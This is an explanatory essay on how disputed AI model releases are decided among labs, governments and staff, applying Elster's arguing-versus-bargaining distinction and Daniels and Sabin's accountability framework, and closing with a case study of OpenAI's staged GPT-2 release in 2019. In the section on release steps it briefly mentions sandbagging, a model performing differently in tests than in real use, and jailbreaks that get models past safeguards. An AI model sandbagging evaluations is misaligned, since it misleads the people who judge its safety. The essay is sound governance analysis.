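# How contested decisions to release AI systems are made among labs, regulators and staff

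## Who can release, delay or withdraw an AI system

AI developers, usually companies, decide whether to release a system, when, to whom and with what safeguards, and later whether to keep it available. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google each make several of these release decisions a year, most without public dispute. Some meet resistance, for example, when a company's own researchers distrust the test results or when users protest because the company withdraws a model they rely on.

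In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found that no standards body existed for responsible release and that the organisations building AI systems largely made their own release decisions. They still do by default, but governments have since gained influence through testing agreements, disclosure laws and, in June 2026, an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models.

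### The range of release options

A chatbot runs on a model made up largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that anyone who holds the weights can reuse, modify or adapt the model. Release options therefore differ in who may send requests to the model and who holds a copy of it. Solaiman distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Five options cover most current practice.

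| Option | Who can use the system | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Change, restrict or stop it at will |
| Selected partners | Vetted organisations or researchers | Revoke access, provided the partners hold no copy of the weights |
| Paid interface (API) | Businesses and programmers who send requests over the internet | Track use, limit the rate of requests, block accounts, replace the model |
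| General availability | Anyone with an account, through an app or website | The same, though a withdrawal now touches many more people |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Publish a newer version, which nobody has to adopt |

A developer can move from one option to the next. In a staged release, it plans these moves in advance and can stop between steps. For example, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. A leak can disrupt the plan. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and meant to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

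Internal deployment belongs in the range because a model can do damage, or be stolen, before any customer sees it. Some models may also stay internal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic staff think some new models may never reach the public. The Axios report draws on more than two dozen people and relies mostly on unnamed sources. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

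News reports sometimes confuse decisions about releasing a model with decisions about training one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a pause in the general release of new frontier models, a limit on the internal use of one model, and a delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pre-training, the first stage of training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported the six weeks as a delay to the release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported it as a delay to pre-training. Delaying pre-training has no direct effect on the models customers already use.

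### Why some releases cannot be taken back

A developer that hosts a model runs it on computers it owns or rents. It can replace the weights overnight, add a filter, drop a customer or turn the whole service off, and the change reaches every user at once. When people download the weights, they run the model on their own machines. The developer can delete the file from its website, but copies remain on other sites and private disks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that no wholesale rollback is possible. The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model, and users can remove content filters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks and fingerprints that might help trace altered copies, but adds that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public.

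When a developer hosts a model, it can still act on faults that critics find after launch. It can't change copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded, so any testing or debate meant to affect those copies has to happen before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in July 2025 for delaying a model with downloadable weights. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Silicon UK quoted him as writing. OpenAI published two such models the following month.

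Open release can be the right choice even though it is irreversible. Solaiman set out the arguments that outsiders can study a downloadable model far more thoroughly and that openness keeps a few rich companies from deciding alone what the technology does. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course, in which developers open a model in tiers as they demonstrate its safety.

A government can order a developer to cut off access to a hosted model, but it cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all users because, it said, it could not reliably apply the restriction to foreign nationals alone. Within weeks the company had added safeguards and the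 government had lifted its curbs on Fable 5, according to Reuters' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout*. Mythos 5 remained open only to some trusted American organisations.

### The steps of a typical release

Large developers plan their releases around a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, dates the first of these policies to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve that had published theirs. The policies began as voluntary promises. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a further document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency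 in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also commits to safeguards during development, and to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that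 flatters its users or gives them poor advice can stay below every threshold, so disputes over such faults have to be handled outside the framework.

After training ends, the developer measures what the model can do, often having already tested unfinished versions. Testers try to draw out its full ability, since a weak result may only mean that they prompted the model poorly. OpenAI also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, as a risk to study.

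Next, developers add safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), and monitor accounts for misuse. Testers then attack these defences with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Some will succeed. Reuters quotes Anthropic's warning that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust against them. Someone must therefore judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, and people who have seen the same test results can disagree.

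Outside testers may examine the model before launch. METR's *Featured Research* lists its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as partnerships with the developer. It lists those of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen publish their models' weights, so testers need no permission, but a developer decides who can test an unreleased hosted model. Government testers also rely largely on developers' cooperation. The main ones are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which was called CAISI until 2026.

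The findings then go to an internal committee. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the executives on whether deployment is safe enough. The executives may approve or reject its recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

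At launch, the developer publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can use the card to check the developer's reasoning against its framework, but the developer chooses what to include, and a card published on launch day can inform debate only after the decision to release has been made. After launch, the developer watches for misuse and faults. If it hosts the model, it can tighten the safeguards, return to an older version or withdraw the model.

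### Formal authority: who may decide

Formal authority, the right to make the decision or overrule it, lies first with the executives and then with the directors, who can restrain them. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, wrote that a committee of its board "has the authority to delay a release" until the company resolves safety concerns. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a promise that its directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. On that reading, a director could not count lost revenue as a reason not to delay a release.

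Governments have a patchwork of powers over AI releases. The June order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which did not require a law written for AI releases. The executive order that President Trump signed the same month set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. CAISSI has no power of its own to stop a launch, and Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal deployment where they judged the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that an earlier version of his plan would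 revive the charge that Anthropic favours strict rules because they would protect its lead.

If somebody sues, courts can restrain both companies and the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Pentagon's power in this case came from being a customer with a great deal of business to withhold.

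### Leverage: who can make a decision costly

People without the right to decide on a release can still make it riskier to overrule them. Safety researchers write the assessments, and an executive who launches despite a negative one will have to explain that choice if something goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had voiced, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company's head of safety systems said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Her statement does not show whether this was the executives' only reason or whether they also feared the consequences of a launch.

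Other employees can talk to reporters, resign or join a competitor. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account and it reflects well on his company, but the effect is plausible where employers compete for few people.

Investors can withhold money or sell their shares, and cloud companies that supply computing power and resell access can bargain over both. Investors may not always favour an early launch. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause in November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut, though one day's trading is weak evidence of why they rose.

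Rivals put pressure on a lab by launching their own systems. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the changes to the policy. Users can complain in public or cancel their subscriptions. Outside critics have only their arguments and their audience, which have more influence on a company that relies on a reputation for caution. Nolan writes that Anthropic faces mounting criticism from an AI safety community it once regarded as its closest ally.

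Authority and leverage can be hard to tell apart. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Altman accepted the testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," in a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, whereas the government had given Anthropic an order two weeks earlier.

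### What makes a release contested

A release becomes contested when someone with authority or leverage objects to its timing, audience, safeguards or later withdrawal, and presses that objection on the people who decide. Objectors do not always want the company to slow down. People criticized OpenAI in 2019 for holding GPT-2 back, and in 2025 for taking GPT-4o away from users who wanted to keep it.

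The most useful cases to compare are well documented in public, preferably by more than one side, and differ in who objected and how the dispute ended. The critics were largely other researchers for GPT-2 and users for GPT-4o. Google was criticized over a missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government stopped Fable 5 and slowed GPT-5.6, while the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra came from inside OpenAI. Some of these models were released late, two (GPT-4o and Fable 5) were withdrawn and later restored, and one was never released to the public. The cases can be compared on five points: criteria, reasons, replies, revision and binding force.

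Selecting cases that are well documented favours disputes that became public. If a safety team talks executives out of a launch in a meeting and nobody leaks it, there is no public record to study. The known cases therefore probably understate how often private persuasion works and overstate the role of publicity.

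## What it would mean for argument to constrain a release decision

When a company delays a model and publishes a careful explanation, the reasons it gives may be the ones that persuaded its executives. The explanation may also hide the fact that they acted because a regulator threatened them or a large customer complained. Telling the two apart requires an account of how argument differs from other kinds of pressure, and a test that doesn't depend on knowing the executives' private thoughts. Political theorists and medical ethicists have worked on both problems, mostly with constitutions and hospital budgets in mind.

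### Arguing and bargaining

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 chapter, the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people try to reach agreement by persuading each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they exchange threats and promises. An argument has to be valid, which listeners judge by whether its facts are true and its principles right, but a threat only has to convince them that the speaker could and would carry it out.

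Most real disputes involve both argument and bargaining. In wage talks, Elster notes, the two sides argue about the firm's finances and the likely rate of inflation, because nobody can bargain over a fact. They then bargain over the wage, under the threat of strikes and lockouts. Similarly, a lab and a government agency can argue about what a test shows and bargain over how many weeks a launch should wait.

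Elster drew most of his evidence from the convention that wrote the US constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 and the French assembly of 1789 to 1791. In Philadelphia, the southern delegates hardly tried to defend slavery on moral grounds. They threatened to leave the Union and pointed out that their states might refuse to ratify, and the threat worked. Elster (1995) stresses in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that such threats rest on resources outside the assembly, such as troops, crowds, foreign allies or the ability to hold out longer than the other side. For a lab, the equivalent resources would be computing power, government contracts and staff whom a competitor would gladly hire.

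People often disguise a threat as a warning. In Elster's terms, a threat is about what the speaker will do, while a warning is about what will happen whatever the speaker does. A union leader who says he won't be able to stop his members from striking is giving a warning, which the employer can check as a factual claim. But the leader may have more control than he admits, or may have stirred up the anger himself before the meeting. The same doubt arises when a research director tells her chief executive that her team will resign over a launch, since she may be reporting what she has heard or organising the resignations herself.

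### Why selfish people give unselfish reasons

Elster asks why people would argue at all if everyone in a debate were rational and selfish, an assumption he concedes is unrealistic. He finds several reasons. Only a general reason will win over listeners who have no stake of their own. A speaker who appears to act on principle looks unwilling to compromise, which helps people who would otherwise have little bargaining power. Public-interest language makes a private deal harder to detect, and it lets the losing side give way without humiliation. There may also be a social norm against open selfishness, with penalties for breaking it.

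People who have to give reasons that others could accept can't ask for everything they want, because an argument that fits the speaker's interest too neatly arouses suspicion. Elster's example is a tax cut for all of the rich and only the rich, defended on the ground that everyone will eventually benefit. The rich would do better to propose a cut that leaves some of them out and includes some poorer people, which is also fairer. Elster calls this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies the phrase to the making of Italy's postwar constitution. Elster thinks the effect makes outcomes fairer on average, though he admits that he is speculating, and he doesn't claim that it makes them more efficient.

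The constraint that argument imposes can be weak. In the 1920s, Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota. It adopted a policy of geographical diversity, which reduced admissions from New York, where many Jewish applicants lived. The policy seemed impartial and even helped a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, but it still served Yale's hidden purpose. A lab could similarly cite safety to justify restrictions that mainly hurt its competitors.

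Publicity strengthens the pressure to give impartial reasons, but it also makes people stubborn. James Madison later explained that the Philadelphia delegates met in secret because men who had taken a public position would have felt obliged to keep it. In Paris the debates were open, and radicals circulated the names of those who voted against them. Elster found that delegates there spoke and voted against their own convictions out of fear. Secrecy makes it easier for people to change their minds, but also to trade favours. Elster therefore recommends private discussion in committees followed by public debate in the full assembly. Italy did this in 1946 and 1947. Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat, partly abandoned his own motion in a closed commission after a Communist leader criticised it, and doubts that he could have done so in the open assembly. By the same logic,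 a lab's safety committee should argue over test results in private, where a member can admit a mistake, and the company should then publish its reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished a model, and each week of delay costs it $10 million. Its engineers need three weeks to fix a weakness that could help attackers, so waiting for the fix costs $30 million. A government agency estimates a 20% chance that the unfixed model would cause a $200 million loss, which the fix would prevent. The expected loss is 0.20 × $200 million = $40 million, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the argument favours delay.

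The lab's researchers then show that models already on the market give attackers most of the same help. Only the harm that this release would add counts, and the added chance is only 5%. The expected loss falls to 0.05 × 200 = 10, and the argument now favours release. The break-even chance is 15%, since 0.15 × 200 = 30. Two sides arguing in good faith would now know to investigate whether the added chance is above or below 15%.

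Suppose instead that the agency ignores the new evidence and threatens to ban the model indefinitely unless the lab waits. A ban also costs the lab 10 a week, so any ban longer than three weeks is worse than the delay. The lab waits, and would do so whether the right figure was 20%, 5% or 1%. The threat can work even if the lab doubts it. If the lab accepts the 5% figure, thinks the agency is as likely as not to impose the ban, and would make the fix during it, refusing has an expected cost of 5, plus another 5 for each week the ban lasts. That is more than the delay's cost of 30 if the lab expects the ban to last more than five weeks.

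In both versions the public sees a three-week delay, perhaps with the same press release. The difference becomes visible only when circumstances change. If argument caused the delay, lowering the estimate from 20% to 5% reverses the decision. If the threat caused it, the decision changes only when the agency becomes unable or unwilling to impose a ban.

The example also counts the whole loss of 200, although most of it might fall on people outside the lab. If the lab would bear only a quarter of the loss, its own expected loss is 10 even at the agency's 20% probability, and a purely selfish lab would release. It could hardly give that reason in public, so a lab that has to defend its decision to outsiders has to count their losses too, or at least appear to.

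### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took up a related problem in health care. Insurers and hospitals cannot pay for every treatment, and reasonable people disagree about who should go without. According to *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, Daniels came to believe that any theory of justice is too general to settle these disputes. He and Sabin therefore asked what would make a decision legitimate, meaning that the people who lose by it can accept the authority of those who made it. A legitimate decision can still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares it to a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial, which a person can accept while believing the defendant committed the crime.

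Daniels and Sabin called their answer accountability for reasonableness, and *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces it to their 1997 article on the limits that health insurers set. Their central demand, quoted in *Who decides who goes first?*, is that the reasons for important limit-setting decisions "should be publicly available" and should be ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. The full framework has four conditions.

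- **Relevance.** The decision rests on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, describes fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation they can justify to each other.
- **Publicity.** Anyone can find out what the decision-makers decided and why.
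- **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it in light of what the challengers say. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* includes revision because of new information.
- **Enforcement.** Voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

Researchers have used the conditions to assess real institutions. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examined a Canadian programme for managing waiting times. The programme's expert panels tried to rely on scientific evidence, and most used similar reasons. But they never stated those reasons explicitly or applied them consistently, and they did not involve the public in the decisions. The study concluded that the programme only partly met the relevance condition.

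These standards describe a good procedure, but their popularity does not show that they change what institutions do. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of health-care purchasers in England, proposed testing the standards' effect by auditing how the purchasers made decisions.

### The five questions

The four conditions need some adjustment to fit AI releases, and they become five questions. A developer usually knows its model's test results before anyone else does, so it can choose a standard that the model happens to pass. Relevance therefore has to include whether the developer set its criteria before seeing the results. Revision and appeals has to be split into two questions, because a company can invite comments and ignore them all. Enforcement is hard to judge until the company has to give something up to follow the rule.

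| Question | What counts as a yes | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Were criteria set beforehand? | Before seeing the results, the decider wrote down which results would lead to release, limits or delay | A standard written afterwards, or one so vague that any result meets it |
| Were reasons published? | Outsiders could read the evidence and reasoning in enough detail to check them, and in time to use them | A statement that the model is safe |
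| Could those affected answer? | Users, staff, outside experts or officials had time to reply and a way to reach the people deciding | Complaints that nobody with authority had to read |
| Could the answer change the decision? | The decision was still open or reversible, and the decider had to deal with the replies | Consultation about downloadable weights after their publication |
| Did the procedure bind the decider when that was costly? | The decider followed it and gave up money, time or an advantage | A rule that required what the decider already wanted |

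Some test results would help attackers if published. A developer that withholds them can still get a yes on the second question if it shows them to an independent reviewer who publishes a judgement. A developer could, for example, publish its reasons as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The fourth question requires evidence that a better objection would have succeeded, such as a written rule about which findings would reverse the decision, or an earlier case in which the same people backed down. The decision itself need not have changed, because a good decision can survive every objection. If a company has never had to give anything up to follow the rules, the right answer to the fifth question is "untested". For the Philadelphia convention, the answer is clearly no. Congress had told the delegates to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation,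 but they wrote a new constitution and required only nine states to agree to it, instead of all of them. Elster concludes that a rule does not constrain people who can ignore it.

The fifth question shows that a procedure governed by argument still involves power. In the worked example, a lab might ignore a sound estimate of 20%, and the threat of a ban would then make it do what the better argument required. The threat becomes a problem if it stays the same after the argument has failed. A ban that the agency can impose for any reason replaces argument instead of enforcing it, unlike a ban that the agency must lift if the estimate falls below 15%.

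### The sceptical case

In *Rationality and Power* (1998), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg described a project to remake the centre of Aalborg, Denmark, which he had studied for years. Planners began with detailed studies and a plan to cut car traffic in the centre by about a third. The local chamber of commerce, speaking for shopkeepers who thought drivers were their best customers, won one change after another, and car traffic rose. City officials had in effect chosen a site for a bus terminal before they compared the alternatives, so the comparison served to justify their choice. Flyvbjerg concluded that power determines what counts as knowledge. He argued that the powerful produce studies that suit them, suppress or reinterpret the others, and have less need of good reasons the more powerful they are.

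The same suspicion applies to system cards, since the developer decides what goes into them. If Flyvbjerg is right, a longer and more technical card might only make the company's release decision look more reasoned.

Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), argued that people who study only open disputes miss much of how power works, because power also keeps some issues off the agenda. He cited the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. For much of that time, the company had little need to argue or threaten, because local people expected it to object. Lukes added that power can shape what people want, so that they never form an objection.

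A lab could score well on all five questions while debating only which safeguards to add before launch. It might never let anyone ask whether it should build such a model, or whether it should limit the model to internal use. Staff who believe a rival will release the same thing next month may not ask even in private.

Other critics object to deliberation itself. Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), cited research finding that men and people of higher status tended to speak more on American juries and to become forepersons. She argued that listeners also give more credit to people who sound calm and general. Iris Marion Young made a related case in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), defending storytelling and rhetoric as ways of giving reasons. Addressing an AI company will be easier for a researcher who writes about thresholds and confidence intervals than for a user who can only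 describe what a model did to her, even when the user knows something the researcher does not.

*The false promise of the better argument* contends that outsiders can neither observe genuine persuasion nor know that it has happened. Scholars who report that the better argument won are therefore relying on their own opinion of which was better, even when they appeal to standards that seem objective, such as universality.

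### Replies, and what evidence would count

Elster argues that talk of the public interest can't all be selfishness in disguise, because if nobody ever cared about the public interest, nobody would gain anything by pretending to. He also gives cases in which people acted against their own advantage. After the fall of Communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel's movement could have written an electoral law that let it sweep the first elections, but it chose proportional representation so that its opponents, including the Communists, would have seats.

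Flyvbjerg's findings also leave some room for argument. He thought reasons counted for more in stable relationships than in open confrontation, where power usually won. This supports settling procedures before a dispute begins, which fits the first of the five questions. Critics of deliberation also have to say what would replace it. Bargaining has its own bias, towards people with money, contracts or the power to impose a ban. Elster says that strong parties bargain while weak ones argue from principle. Young's own remedy was to accept more kinds of reasons, which a company could do by treating users' accounts as evidence.

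Lukes is harder to answer, because the five questions test how a decision-maker handled an objection and reveal little about objections that nobody raised. Published criteria help somewhat, because a reader can see what they leave out. But a comparison of public disputes will still understate the power to keep objections from being raised.

The difficulty about persuasion is easier to handle, because a test can look at what people did without settling what they believed. The best evidence that argument mattered would be a decision that changed after new findings while everyone's leverage stayed the same. Other evidence would be a company giving up revenue because its own published criteria required it, or critics winning a change with no lawyers, customers or votes behind them. The sceptics would gain support if a company gave its reasons only after it had committed itself, if officials treated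 two models with similar test results differently because one developer was out of favour, or if internal records showed that executives had ruled an option out before anyone could discuss it. In many cases, new evidence and a new threat will arrive in the same week. The outcome will then not show which one mattered, and it is better to say so than to credit either.

### Why the power to revise cuts both ways

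A procedure that never allows revision will preserve mistakes. If the lab in the example had bound itself to the agency's first estimate, it would have spent 30 to avoid an expected loss of 10. Daniels and Sabin made revision one of their conditions, and a developer of fast-changing technology needs it more than a hospital does.

People who can revise a decision can often revise the rule behind it too. Elster predicted that parliaments that write their own constitutions would keep wide powers to amend them, and he found that in Eastern Europe after 1989 they mostly did. Romania required a referendum for amendments, but its deputies could get around this by overruling the constitutional court with a two-thirds vote. Czech legislators gave themselves such broad immunity from prosecution that, in Elster's words, they "used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties".

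A developer that writes its own safety framework has a similar freedom. If it loosens a threshold shortly before a launch, it may have learned that the threshold was wrong or only that it was expensive to meet, and either way it will probably say the threshold was wrong. Revising a threshold because of evidence supports a yes to the fourth question, while revising it to avoid the expense means a no to the fifth. The timing of the change can help distinguish the two, as can whether the company would accept the same reasoning from a competitor and whether it ever tightens a rule when the evidence supports doing so.

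Making rules very hard to change also has a drawback. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people who never agreed to it. The usual defence is that people bind themselves while sober against what they might do when drunk. Elster objects that most constitutions are written after a crisis, when the people writing them may not be especially sober. A company's safety rules can have the same defect if it writes them in the weeks after a scandal, and changes in AI models may make those rules outdated within a year.

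Elster's remedies try to separate the people who write a rule from those who would profit by it. He would have a specially elected assembly write the constitution and not serve as an ordinary legislature. The French assembly partly did this in 1791 when, on Robespierre's proposal, it barred its own members from the first legislature under the new constitution. Elster also suggests delaying when a new constitution takes effect, so that its writers think less about their immediate advantage. A lab could have outsiders approve changes to its framework and apply any looser rule only from the next model onwards. It could then correct a bad threshold without clearing the current model for release. But the finished model would have to wait under a rule that everyone might by then agree was mistaken, and a company with a close rival would be tempted to make an exception.

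## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release under public criticism

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research lab in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it generated an account of an expedition by a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

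OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). AI researchers usually published a model like this with the paper, but OpenAI released only a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss its strategy publicly in six months.

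*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, gives some of the reasoning behind the decision. A senior OpenAI member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said staff grew more worried as the model improved during training. People told him not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. He said that, besides its concern about misuse, OpenAI wanted to make a symbolic break with the habit of publishing everything. It also wanted to frame the debate before Google did, because Google researchers had just described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar model. This is one anonymous insider's recollection, but it is more candid than a company statement would be.

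### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI did not say that larger versions would follow, and it introduced the term "staged release" only in May. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. But in OpenAI's own report on the case, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that the company had chosen a staged release from the start.

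| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI said it knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | On familiar subjects, about half of the full model's samples were reasonable. The scale of the risk was unclear. |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a model this good. It carried much less risk than the full one. |
| 20 August | 774 million | Readers found selected samples almost as credible as real news. Programs for detecting them were too unreliable. |
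| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the previous one. There was still no strong evidence of misuse. |

In May, OpenAI also began sharing the larger versions with selected outside researchers, a forerunner of the partner-only releases of 2026. In one experiment at Cornell University, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples beforehand. In August, OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 and wrote the same day that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

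The November findings were mixed too. Cornell's readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI said the small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists or jihadists. OpenAI's own detection program was about 95% accurate, but in August the company had estimated that a usable one would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

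OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, which had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention to the February announcement had prompted the discussion. They acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

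### The critics' case

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special. One researcher joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Shevlane agrees that the methods were familiar but thinks the quality of the writing was new. He argues that because AI usually advances in small steps, it is hard to say which step makes a model too risky to publish.

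The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published arguments on both sides. The open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to publish the model. Another contributor replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that comparisons with older tools such as Photoshop missed the point, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

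Critics also complained that secrecy hurt research, including research on defences. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group too little access to study the problem. In about two months his team built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, and adapted it to recognise such articles. It identified text from the Grover models with 92% accuracy. Zellers gave the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online. His work supports giving researchers access, but it is weaker evidence that publishing a model is safe. Websites would have to run a detector on everything their users posted, and forgers could change their methods to avoid it.

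Critics also suspected a publicity stunt, and some resented that journalists had tried the model before other scientists could. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly call its model dangerous without also claiming a breakthrough. Cameron's account partly supports the critics. He said OpenAI did want attention, but for the question of what researchers should publish.

Finally, critics argued that withholding the model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. OpenAI had already acknowledged that others could copy its work. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many people could do so at first and allow time for discussion.

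### A rehearsal for stronger systems

OpenAI also told its critics that the GPT-2 release was partly practice. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that researchers who hoped to build human-level AI would need many past examples of how to handle risky work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Cameron said that if researchers did not start changing their habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release might set a useful precedent, but had done little good in this case because the model was so easy to copy.

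No finding about GPT-2 could refute this argument, because a harmless model is as useful for practice as a dangerous one. The critics who asked for proof of danger and the staff who wanted a rehearsal were therefore partly arguing about different questions. OpenAI had contributed to the confusion in February by calling the release an experiment while giving the danger of misuse as its reason for withholding the model.

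The rehearsal argument did persuade one person who could have upset the plan. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. Clark and two of the model's developers talked with him for about an hour. He learned from the conversation but still meant to publish. Then Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that researchers needed to learn to respect each other's caution before somebody built a dangerous system. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private.

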